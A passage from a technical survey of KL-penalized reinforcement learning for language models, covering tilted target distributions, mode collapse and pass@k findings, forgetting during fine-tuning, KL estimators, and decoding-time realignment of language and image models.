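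Anyone with the base model and the test can sample from the filtered model without training, by drawing outputs and discarding the failures. This takes 1/A draws per passing output on average. The surviving samples can also help explain why a tuned model's correct answers are repetitive. If the samples are just as repetitive, the target itself was narrow. If they are more varied, training reduced the variety.

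### Penalty strength, pass rate and cost

Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). If m is the target pass rate, then

m/(1−m) = exp(1/β) · A/(1−A)

and solving for the penalty strength gives

1/β = log(m/(1−m)) + log((1−A)/A)

The KL divergence from the base model at that point is

m·log(m/A) + (1−m)·log((1−m)/(1−A))

which rises to −log A as m approaches one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* uses these formulas to argue that β is a poor setting to choose by hand. A 90 percent pass rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model passes 10 percent of the time, and about 0.45 if it passes half the time.

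| Base pass rate A | β for a 90% pass rate | KL cost at 90% | KL cost at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.147 | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.10 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 0.50 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | no tuning needed | 0 | 0.11 |

The paper recommends choosing m instead, estimating A from a batch of base-model samples, and computing β from m and A. However, A varies between prompts. A β of 0.228 multiplies the odds of passing by 81 on every prompt, which raises a base pass rate of one half to 98.8 percent but a base pass rate of one in a thousand to only 7.5 percent.

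Real tests are also sometimes wrong. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) studied tests that randomly reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. In their analysis of GRPO without a penalty, the outcome depends on the share of correct answers that pass minus the share of wrong answers that pass. The noise slows learning but doesn't change the final accuracy if this difference is positive, whereas the model learns to give wrong answers if it is negative. They found the same boundary when they trained a small model on Python problems with artificial noise.

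With a KL penalty toward the base model, however, noise changes the endpoint. If the average reward gap between correct and wrong answers is d instead of 1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of exp(d/β). At A = 0.1 and β = 0.228, a perfect test gives 90 percent correct answers, while a test with d = 0.5 gives only 50 percent. Consistent mistakes are worse than random ones. If a test always accepts a particular wrong answer, the odds of that answer against the correct ones are the same in the filtered model as in the base model.

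### When the network cannot represent the target

A language model generates text from left to right, so to match the filtered model it must compute, at every step, how likely each possible next token is to lead to a pass. For some simple tests, no standard left-to-right network can compute these probabilities. Memorizing one correct answer is much easier, because the network only has to give one token a high probability at each step.

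The penalized objective can then be higher for a policy that gives the memorized answer. The objective values of two policies differ by the difference in their pass rates minus β times the difference in their KL divergences from the base model. If β is small enough, even a small advantage in pass rate outweighs the loss of variety.

For example, *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers five outputs with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which the first three pass. It compares two candidate policies. The first stays close to the filtered model and passes 93 percent of the time. The second puts 88 percent of its probability on the third output and passes 98 percent of the time. The KL divergences from the base model are about 0.44 for the first and 1.22 for the second, so the second scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064. The filtered model would score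 higher than both at those values of β, but the network may be unable to represent it.

The paper then trains a very small model on sequences of three tokens, each of which is 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, as nine of the 27 possible sequences do. The base model uses both earlier tokens to pick the last one, and it passes about 35 percent of the time. The tuned model is a bigram model, which uses only the preceding token. It has no access to the first token when it picks the last, so it cannot represent the filtered model. The paper computes every probability exactly, so there is no sampling error.

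At 1/β = 5, the exact tilted distribution would pass 98.8 percent of the time and keep all nine passing sequences in the same proportions as the base model. The bigram model instead put 97 percent of its probability on three of them: 63 percent on (0,0,0), 20 percent on (1,1,1) and 14 percent on (2,2,2). The other six got almost no probability, though the filtered model gives them about 49 percent. At 1/β = 10, the bigram model put 97 percent on (0,0,0) alone. The pattern was the same with eight random base models.

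The bigram restriction, to which the paper attributes the collapse, explains only part of it. To pass every time, a bigram model must end each sequence with a token that depends only on the middle one, so it can use at most three sequences, one for each middle token. This explains the fall from nine sequences to three, but not the fall from three to one. A bigram model could always start with 0, choose the middle token with the base model's probabilities, and always end with 0. It would pass every time and be closer to the base model than a policy that nearly always writes (0,0,0). This broader policy scores higher on the penalized objective, but gradient ascent failed to find it.

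The restriction also left no good alternative to the model that optimizes the objective. The bigram model with the smallest KL(π\*‖π) covers the passing sequences much better, but it passes only 39 percent of the time, hardly more often than the base model.

### Collapse on the way to the target

The same paper reports that collapse also occurs when the tuned model sees both of the earlier tokens and can represent the filtered model exactly. At small β, the early gradient toward a higher pass rate pulls the model into a narrow policy before it gets near the target. Starting from a model already tuned at a moderate β largely avoids the collapse, which suggests that neither the target nor the network's limits are the only cause.

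*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* offers a rival account, in which maximizing average reward is itself the cause. It models training as gradient ascent with one adjustable number, a logit, for each outcome. For outcomes i and j, with current probabilities p and advantages a (reward minus the current average reward), the equation is

rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

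If both outcomes pass, their advantages are equal, and the more common one becomes more probable relative to the other only because the model produces it more often.

Suppose two passing outcomes start with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and a failing one starts at 0.5. According to this equation, the ratio between the passing outcomes grows from 1.5 to about 4.8 by the time 99 percent of outputs pass, and to about 38 at 99.99 percent. The filtered model would keep it at 1.5. Rad and colleagues derive the same kind of dynamics for GRPO, in which the correct solution with the highest initial probability eventually dominates. GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes how fast the probabilities move but not the path they follow.

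The mechanism is real, but Rad and colleagues overstate their case when they call collapse independent of the optimization algorithm. They also analyze an update that maximizes the same average reward while penalizing KL divergence from the current model at each step. This update multiplies each probability by the exponential of its advantage, so all passing outcomes grow by the same factor and their odds relative to one another never change. Average reward still rises to its maximum. The collapse therefore comes from combining average reward with ordinary gradient steps on the logits.

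With a penalty toward the base model, the only resting point in the same one-logit-per-outcome setting that gives every outcome positive probability is the tilted distribution, which keeps the base model's odds between equally rewarded outcomes. But the pull back toward those odds is proportional to β, so when β is small, training can narrow a model quickly and then take a very long time to undo the narrowing. This would explain why most of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with two equally rewarded integers settled on the one that was likelier at the start. The few exceptions could come from chance, because GRPO estimates its updates from small groups of samples.

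The rival paper's experiments fit this narrower version of its claim. In one, a program moving on a grid could reach either of two equally rewarded endpoints, one by 35 paths and the other by 7. If all paths start out equally likely, the filtered model reaches the first endpoint five times in six. GRPO reached it almost every time, well above that target rate.

A second experiment used HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a model must propose many different hypotheses that fit the same data. With a KL penalty, GRPO recovered 16, 32 and 10 percent of the valid hypotheses on three tasks. Dividing each reward by the outcome's current frequency raised this to 44, 90 and 61 percent. This gain is evidence of wider coverage but not of a closer match to the filtered model, because the correction has a different target. With pass-or-fail rewards and no KL penalty, it makes all passing outcomes equally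 likely, which removes the base model's influence on their relative probabilities, as MARA does.

### Measurements on reasoning models

Researchers usually measure the loss of variety with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes, averaged over problems. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares tuned models with the base models they were trained from, on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The tuned models did better with one attempt, but on the mathematics benchmarks the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems than its tuned version at k = 128. As training went on, pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell.

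Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the 25 hardest problems that the base model could solve in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer followed from valid reasoning.

The exact tilted distribution could not produce these crossing curves on its training problems. It raises the pass rate on every problem that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so it also raises pass@k for every k. Less variety among correct answers would not lower pass@k either, since a model that always gives the same correct answer has a pass@k of 100 percent. Pass@k can fall below the base model's only if correct answers have become rarer on some problems.

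Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 percent of the time, and a tuned model always solves the first and never the second. The tuned model's pass@k is 50 percent at every k. The base model's pass@k starts at 10 percent and rises above 50 percent at k = 7. Some of the loss in the real measurements may reflect poor transfer, because most of the benchmark problems were not in the training set.

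Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms by subtracting the tuned model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256. In pooling terms, this difference estimates how far the tuned model is from the filtered model, which would solve on its first attempt any problem the base model can ever solve. The difference was large for all six algorithms.

They conclude that the base model bounds what this kind of training can achieve. The pool implies a weaker limit, because a correct answer that the base model gives once in a billion attempts is still in its support, and the filtered model would give that answer or another correct one every time. Training falls short of this limit because it has to sample a passing answer before it can reinforce one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for the opposite conclusion when training follows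 a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems.

In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) found a similar crossover in formal theorem proving. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and tested it on 200 others. The model tuned using GRPO without a KL penalty had a much higher pass@1 than the base model, but by k = 16 the base model had the higher pass@k. Many theorems of medium or high difficulty became easy for the tuned model, but it could no longer prove some others in 256 attempts. For one theorem, it wrote the same proof 16 times.

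A KL penalty with β = 0.1 reduced the number of lost theorems to three, though fewer theorems became easier. The penalty seems to have worked mainly by holding the model near its starting point, and probably not by bringing it to the target. Reaching the target at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of passing by about 22,000, enough to raise a 1 percent pass rate to 99.6 percent, but hard theorems tended to stay hard. This comparison is inexact because the test theorems were new to the model.

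Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had less success with the usual penalty in *The Choice of Divergence*. With or without it, their tuned models had lower pass@k and solved only about 85 percent of the problems they had solved before tuning. On tasks unlike the training data, results were worse with the penalty than without it. They argue that the penalty actively narrows the model. Kruszewski and colleagues' result suggests that this doesn't always happen, and the two teams used different models and tasks.

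### When whole strategies compete

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, report a more severe failure. They trained small Qwen and Phi models with several algorithms, and accuracy on competition mathematics rose for a time, then dropped abruptly. Penalties based on KL divergence or on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, did not prevent the drop. A model that had merely settled on one correct answer per problem would not lose accuracy.

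Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to competition between strategies, which they define as groups of reasoning traces that training updates strengthen or weaken together. They argue that training concentrates each problem's probability on one strategy, but good accuracy across many problems requires several strategies. They did not find the same link between concentration and collapse on GPQA, a science test with four answer choices, and they note that their argument does not apply when there are so few possible answers.

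They also prove that a fixed KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty cannot prevent concentration on the best strategy if its reward lead is large enough relative to β. This is consistent with the filtered model, because that model removes individual failing answers, while their result applies when the network can only make a strategy as a whole more or less likely. Suppose two strategies are equally common under the base model, and their answers pass 90 and 60 percent of the time. Removing the failures leaves the strategies with 60 and 40 percent of the remaining answers. If the network can only reweight whole strategies, the average rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 act like graded rewards, and the odds in favor of the first strategy become exp(0.3/β), or about 400 to 1 at β = 0.05.

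A network that cannot separate good and bad uses of a strategy is another example of one that cannot represent its target. Huang and colleagues provide some support for this reading. When they compared correct answers to mathematics problems, an update that reinforced one answer tended to reinforce others that used the same method, but had a weak or opposite effect on answers that used a different method.

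Their remedy, Mesh Learning, prompts the model with four different solution methods during training and penalizes any method that gains probability faster than the others. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 56.7 percent, compared with 43.3 percent for the best other training method. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference is about four problems. Mesh Learning also improved pass@128 by 32.6 points. The prompts brought little or no improvement without the penalty, which suggests that the benefit came from keeping several solution methods in use.

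None of these studies separates the effects of the network's limits from those of the training path in a full-size model. The tuned models they compared had at most 32 billion parameters, so the studies don't show how much variety models lose in the largest training runs.

### Training toward the filtered model directly

We can't train a model to match the filtered model by minimizing the usual KL divergence, KL(π‖π\*), because it is infinite for any model that sometimes fails. The reverse, KL(π\*‖π), is finite for ordinary language models. It averages over passing outputs, so it heavily penalizes a model for assigning too little probability to any answer that the filtered model gives often.

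The simplest way to minimize it is to sample from the base model, keep the passing outputs, and train the model to imitate them. But a network that cannot match the target may spread probability onto failing outputs to cover all the passing ones, as the bigram model with the 39 percent pass rate did.

Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of divergences that runs between the two directions of KL. An α near 0 gives KL(π\*‖π), and an α near 1 behaves almost like ordinary reward maximization. In between, the training signal for a passing output grows with (π\*(x)/π(x))^(1−α), so correct answers that the model underweights relative to π\* get a stronger signal. Computing π\*(x) requires the base pass rate for each problem, which they estimate from samples during training. They also cap the signal because training at low α is otherwise unstable.

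On the Lean theorems, α = 0.25 gave the highest pass@256 of any method tested and a higher pass@1 than the base model, while losing only three theorems. Values of α at or above 0.995 matched ordinary reinforcement learning on pass@1 and typically kept more coverage. All these runs had the same target, so the differences must come from how training approached it. The evidence covers one base model and one task.

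Li and colleagues apply a related idea only to problems that the base model nearly always solves. They store one correct answer to each and train the tuned model to keep those answers likely. They use no penalty on the remaining problems. The stored answers are in effect samples from the filtered model, so this version of their method minimizes KL(π\*‖π) on the easy problems. In tests on mathematics and database queries, with models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, their approach achieved higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO.

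These methods change both the path of training and the best policy a limited network can reach. Kruszewski and colleagues propose an experiment to help distinguish the two effects, in which α starts low and rises gradually. If the final model keeps more variety than one trained at the high α throughout, the path matters. If it ends up equally narrow, the network's limits are the more likely cause.

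## Behavior on prompts outside the training set

A language model has a separate distribution over replies for each prompt. KL-penalized training averages its objective over a set of training prompts s:

J(π) = average over s of [ (average of r(s, x) under π(·|s)) − β·KL(π(·|s)‖π0(·|s)) ]

If training could adjust each prompt's distribution independently, the optimum would be a separate tilted distribution for each training prompt, with its own normalizer. Prompts outside the training set do not appear in J. Two models that match on the training prompts have the same J even if one answers a new prompt as the base model would and the other answers it with gibberish, so the pooling view does not determine how a trained model answers that prompt.

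If a model were a lookup table with one row per prompt, training would leave the rows for prompts outside the training set unchanged. A neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some prompts changes its replies to others. Suppose the base model refuses each of two prompts 90 percent of the time, and a single weight sets the odds of refusal for both. Training gives a reward of 1 for answering the first prompt, with β = 0.25, and does not include the second. The odds of answering the first prompt rise by a factor of e⁴, so refusals fall to 14 percent. Refusals of the second prompt also fall to 14 percent, without lowering J.

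If the second prompt is added to the training set and all replies to it get the same reward, its tilted distribution is the base model's, with 90 percent refusals. The shared weight cannot produce refusal rates of 14 percent on the first prompt and 90 percent on the second, and the best compromise is 55 percent on both.

Mathematical guarantees about other tasks therefore need the KL divergence on those tasks' prompts. *TMS* (2026) proves that if scores range from 0 to 1, the average score on a held-out task changes by at most the average of √(2·KL(π‖π0)) over that task's prompts. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar limit from the KL divergence per token on text written by the old model. This second limit is loose for long replies. With 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.0001 per token, it allows the score to change by 22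 percent of its range.

### Forgetting and divergence on the new task

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities during training on a new task. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, report that the KL divergence on the new task's prompts predicts this loss, although no theorem guarantees it. They compared reinforcement learning, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, on picking up a can in simulation.

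To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and coding. They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reduced them substantially. The difference was largest in mathematics.

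The well-known R² of 0.96 comes from a much smaller experiment than the one on language models, where the R² was 0.71. R² is the share of the variation that a fitted curve accounts for. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network on two tasks, classifying pictures of clothing and naming a digit with the same parity (odd or even) as a handwritten one. They then tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much its accuracy on clothing fell. A quadratic curve relating this drop to the KL divergence on the digits had an R² of 0.96, and runs of both training methods fell on it.

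These fits use KL(π0‖π), the reverse of the usual training penalty, KL(π‖π0). The choice made little difference in the small network, where KL(π‖π0) gave an R² of 0.93. Measures of how far the weights had moved gave at most 0.58. In principle, though, the two directions can differ sharply. The filtered model has the smallest KL(π‖π0) of any model that always passes the filter, but its KL(π0‖π) is infinite if the base model has any chance of failing it.

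Shenfeld and colleagues also built an ideal set of labels for supervised fine-tuning by sampling each image's label from the model filtered to labels with the correct parity. Training on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the distribution a model learns matters more for forgetting than the training algorithm.

They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy training, meaning training on samples from the current model. It can therefore only reweight replies that the model already gives, while supervised examples may be replies it would almost never write. In the chemistry task, an on-policy method that used only correct replies caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, which also uses incorrect ones. Methods that used other models' replies caused more forgetting, whether or not they included incorrect examples.

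Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a proof that policy-gradient training, which includes GRPO, converges to the passing policy closest to the base model. The proof assumes that each update completes a projection onto the reweighted distribution, but a real gradient step only begins that projection and can favor replies that are already common. The proof therefore gives a reason to expect small changes, but it does not show that training finds the smallest one. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they have no mechanism linking divergence on the new task to damage on other tasks.

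### A less regular relation

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. They then tested each model on the tasks it wasn't tuned on, as well as on a mathematics benchmark and two safety benchmarks. Across their two smallest models, the correlation between KL(π0‖π) and forgetting was only 0.52.

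The correlation of 0.52 is not directly comparable with 0.96. It corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight line, and the relevant comparison is with the 0.71 for language models, which came from a more flexible curve. Chen and colleagues also estimated each divergence from only 100 examples, which adds noise.

A larger part of the gap may come from combining tasks with very different scales. The divergences run from 35 to 1,255 on Countdown but from 0.4 to 61 on the other two tasks, while the amounts of forgetting are similar. Calculated separately for each task from the published values, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for each of the others. A curve that fits one task well may not fit another, because the damage from a given change depends on which weights the old and new tasks share.

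These higher correlations are based on six models per task, and they mostly reflect the difference between GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. Among the supervised runs, a larger divergence often came with less forgetting. After training on general knowledge, one Qwen model had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points on other tasks, while a Llama model tuned with GRPO had a divergence of 4.1 and lost 0.3.

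The Qwen model had learned from its own correct replies, which Chen and colleagues collected once, before training. Such replies are samples from the filtered model, so on Shenfeld and colleagues' account they should have caused little forgetting. They caused more, likely because Chen and colleagues drew only five replies per prompt and kept the correct ones. A model trained repeatedly on so few texts can learn those texts instead of the distribution they came from. Collecting new replies from the current model at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

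Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained models on news-style and biomedical documents and found no consistent relation between forgetting and divergence on those documents. Across two models, two sets of documents and two measures of forgetting, the correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.54. Each figure comes from only a handful of runs. None of the runs used reinforcement learning, so they lacked the contrast between reinforcement learning and other training methods that drives the higher correlations reported elsewhere.

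Instruction following, mathematics and coding seem to be the most fragile abilities. They had improved most when developers turned the pretrained models into assistants, and they suffered the largest losses after the later fine-tuning. Across benchmarks, the correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in a fourth. The later fine-tuning seems to have moved the models partly back toward their pretrained versions.

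On current evidence, divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign when comparing training methods on a single task, but it is a poor substitute for testing the abilities the model should keep.

### Does the penalty protect other abilities?

The KL penalty explains little of reinforcement learning's advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty, and Chen and colleagues found that removing their penalty (β = 0.05) barely changed forgetting, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

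Luo and colleagues trained models that process images and text on five tasks in sequence. With GRPO and no penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3 percent when tested on each task just after learning it, but 48.5 percent across all five at the end. With the penalty, it averaged 58.7 and 52.2 percent. The penalty reduced the drop from 10.9 points to 6.5, but they found no consistent benefit across three model sizes. The average fell by 22.5 points with supervised fine-tuning and by only 2.4 with their own method, which discourages changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks.

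Supervised fine-tuning with an added KL penalty gives mixed results too. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that training on news-style documents cut a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's mathematics score from 37.2 to 23.9, while adding a penalty with β = 0.1 brought it back to 36.2. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 49.9 to 24.5, and the same penalty raised it only to 27.6. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which trains biased behaviors into models for research, found that a penalty on the training replies did not improve any measure of preserved ability beyond noise.

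A stronger penalty on the same prompts may not help. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that a penalty 100 times the default strength did not fully reverse declines on reading-comprehension benchmarks. Mixing in pretraining text worked better. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) found the ordinary penalty adequate for common sense and reading comprehension, but not for tasks that were strictly code or mathematics.

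The pooling view suggests also measuring the KL penalty on prompts outside the training set. If all replies to such a prompt earn the same reward, the optimum for that prompt is the base model. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) supports this approach. Adding data that resembled the original training data, along with a weak KL penalty, reduced forgetting more than sevenfold while the model learned the new task equally well.

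The added data may not need to be extensive, because shared weights can also spread the penalty's effect. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained a model to predict how its answers would change under altered prompts and applied a KL penalty on 1 percent of the training samples. On held-out transcripts, the divergence before the prediction question was only 0.03, about the same as the divergence caused by storing the weights at 4-bit precision.

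### Estimating the penalty

Calculating KL(π‖π0) exactly would require a sum over every possible reply, so training programs estimate it from samples. Two common estimates for each sampled token are

K1 = log(π/π0)

K3 = π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π)

Both are correct on average over samples from π, and K3 usually varies less. Programs can subtract the estimate from the reward, treating it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it.

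A KL estimate with the right average can still produce the wrong gradient. Changing the model changes both the estimate for each sample and how often that sample occurs. Differentiating the estimate in the loss includes only the first effect, while subtracting it from the reward includes only the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero, so K1 gives the correct gradient in the reward but no penalty on average in the loss.

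Suppose a prompt has two one-token replies, with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) under the base model and (0.1, 0.9) under the current model. Both estimates average 1.76, the true divergence. The pull in the table is the average rate at which each version of the penalty would raise the log-odds of the first reply, which the current model gives less often than the base model does.

| Estimate and placement | Pull toward the base model | Behavior in training |
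|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.40 (correct) | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.40 | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.80 | Stable |

Using the K3 estimate in the reward pushes the model away from the base model here. The estimate is 5.8 for the first reply and 1.3 for the second, so the penalty is larger for the reply that the model should give more often.

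The training behavior in the last column comes from *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025), which reports experiments tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, the version that GRPO popularized, even though its gradient is incorrect. The paper shows that this version acts like a penalty on KL(π0‖π) at each token, so for one-token replies the optimum is that of the swapped penalty rather than the tilted distribution.

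K1 in the reward gave better final models than K3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, the Qwen model's average relative improvement was 6.21 percent on mathematics tests and 19.06 percent on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were outside the training domain. The Llama model improved more on mathematics (15.94 percent) than on the science questions (3.65 percent). The evidence therefore does not show that the correct gradient, which K1 in the reward provides, helps more on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

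### Training without a penalty

Some recipes for reasoning models, including DAPO and GSPO, drop the KL penalty so the model can learn more freely. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a larger penalty in GRPO delayed training collapse but substantially lowered accuracy in mathematics.

Without a KL penalty, the objective does not include the base model, which affects training only by providing the initial weights and the first samples.

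On-policy sampling seems to keep many such runs close to that starting point, but less reliably when the samples come from an older copy of the model, which large training runs often use to save time. Shah and colleagues found that training this way could become unstable without a penalty, and that either K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it.

Distance from the new task also matters. Chen and colleagues simulated training with a mixture of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The on-policy method preserved the old curve when the new target was nearby, but began to lose it as they moved the target further away.

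## Changing the penalty after training by mixing two models' predictions

Developers who tune a model with a KL penalty must choose β before training starts. They usually find a good value by training several models at different strengths and comparing them, which is expensive for large models. The pooling view offers a shortcut, because the base model and one tuned model together determine the optimum for every other β. Give the base model weight 1−λ and the tuned optimum πᵦ weight λ:

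π0(x)^(1−λ) · πᵦ(x)^λ

∝ π0(x)^(1−λ) · [π0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)]^λ

= π0(x) · exp(λ·r(x)/β)

After rescaling, the last line is the tilted distribution for penalty strength β/λ. The calculation doesn't require the reward function, because the ratio πᵦ/π0 already contains it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) derived this identity in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* and used it to adjust language models while they generate text.

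In the earlier example with base probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards 0, 1 and 2, tuning at β = 1 gives (0.28, 0.38, 0.34). Setting λ = 2 means squaring each of these probabilities, dividing it by its base probability and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This gives (0.07, 0.27, 0.66), the exact optimum for β = 0.5.

### Restoration and extrapolation

For λ between 0 and 1, the mixture is an ordinary logarithmic pool that partly restores the base model's behavior. The log-odds between any two outputs lie a fraction λ of the way from their base value to their tuned value. In the four-reply example tuned at β = 0.5, setting λ = 0.5 raises the harmful reply's probability from 33.5 to about 617 in a million and the evasive reply's from 5.3 to 13.2 percent. A single λ applies to every change from training, so it can't restore one behavior and leave another suppressed. It also can't restore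 an output that the tuned model gives a probability of exactly zero. For example, pooling the base model with the filtered model gives the filtered model for any positive λ.

When λ exceeds 1, the base model has a negative weight, so the pool divides by a power of its probabilities. This extrapolates past the fine-tuned model in the direction that training moved the distribution.

The identity assumes that training reached the optimum. If it did not, the pool still uses β·log(π/π0) as the reward, so extrapolation magnifies training errors along with intended changes. Suppose two equally good replies each have a base probability of 0.5, and imperfect training leaves them at 0.6 and 0.4. Pooling with λ = 5 increases the odds between them from 1.5 to 1 to about 7.6 to 1, although the true optimum keeps them equally likely at every β.

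Errors on rare tokens can do more damage. Suppose a stray token has a probability of one in 100 million under the base model and one in a million under the tuned model, while a sensible token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. At λ = 5, the stray token becomes more than ten times as likely as the sensible one.

### Pooling one token at a time

Computing the exact pool would require a sum over all possible replies. Liu and colleagues' procedure, decoding-time realignment (DeRa), pools the two models' next-token distributions instead:

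1. Give both models the prompt and the reply so far.
2. Take each model's logits, which are unnormalized log-probabilities for every possible next token.
3. Multiply the tuned model's logits by λ and the base model's by 1−λ, then add them.
4. Exponentiate the sums and rescale them so that they add up to one.
5. Draw a token from this distribution, append it to the reply, and repeat until the reply ends.

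This stepwise pooling gives the same distribution as pooling whole replies when λ = 0 or λ = 1, but generally not at other values of λ. Take the earlier refusal example, with distributions (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), and suppose that both refusals begin with "Sorry" and the helpful answer begins with "Sure". Both models assign "Sorry" a probability of 0.6, so DeRa with λ = 0.5 does too, whereas pooling whole replies with the same λ gives a probability of 0.528.

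The difference comes from the normalizers. Before its final rescaling, the whole-reply pool equals DeRa's probability for a reply times the normalizers from every step of that reply. The normalizer is 1 at the first token, but after "Sorry" it is 0.745 because the models disagree about how to continue. Multiplying DeRa's 0.6 for "Sorry" by 0.745 and rescaling gives 0.528. DeRa rescales at every step, which loses this information about later tokens.

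The gap can be much larger under extrapolation. If the first distribution is the base model, the second is the tuned model, and λ = 2, DeRa still gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6, while the whole-reply pool gives it 0.863. Tuning made the second reply five times as likely, which implies a high reward. But it left the probability of the first token unchanged, so DeRa can favor that reply only after drawing "Sorry".

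### Comparisons with retrained language models

Liu and colleagues first tested DeRa on news summarization with the T5-small model. They tuned the model at β = 0.1 with an artificial reward for summaries between 40 and 50 tokens long. As they varied λ, DeRa's summaries received about the same reward as those from models retrained at the matching β, and had similar lengths. The quality of the summaries fell as the length reward rose, with both DeRa and retraining.

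They then tuned T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts, again at β = 0.1, and tried values of λ from 0.5 to 10, equivalent to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. A larger model, PaLM 2, compared summaries of 1,000 posts. DeRa's win rates closely followed those of the retrained models, even for λ above 1. With both methods, the original penalty appeared too strong.

However, two models can win equally often with quite different summaries. Liu and colleagues also took pairs of summaries and measured how often each model assigned the higher average log-probability per token to the one humans preferred. This tests the identity more directly because it uses the models' probabilities. DeRa and retraining agreed well at small λ but diverged as λ increased.

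DeRa may still be accurate enough to guide a search for β. Liu and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7b, a chat model tuned at β = 0.1, with λ from 0 to 2. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, suggested that λ = 0.5 would reduce performance only slightly. The researchers retrained the model at the matching β of 0.2, and it scored 7.23 out of 10, compared with 7.37 for the original. The retrained model also did better than the original at mathematics, which this kind of tuning often weakens.

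### Comparisons with retrained image models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. At each step, it specifies a normal distribution for the slightly cleaner image. If the base and tuned models use the same variance, their pool is also normal, with that variance and a mean of (1−λ) times the base mean plus λ times the tuned mean. *DeRaDiff* (Manujith, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula at every step, so it too pools steps instead of finished outputs.

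They tuned the image generator SDXL at six penalty strengths β from 500 to 10,000, then used each tuned model to approximate the other five, with λ from 0.05 to 20. The table shows the results starting from the model tuned at β = 2,000. PickScore is a learned measure of which images people prefer, averaged here over 500 prompts. The starting model scored 0.2313.

| Target β | λ | PickScore after retraining | PickScore with DeRaDiff |
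|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |

Over all pairs of SDXL models, the average PickScore error was 0.15 percent of the mean score for λ up to 1 and 2.1 percent for larger λ. In the same two ranges, the errors were 0.26 and 1.4 percent for a second preference score, and 0.43 and 1.3 percent for a measure of how well images match their prompts. For an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, the errors on the three measures were 0.33 to 0.45 percent for λ up to 1 and 0.9 to 2.1 percent for larger λ.

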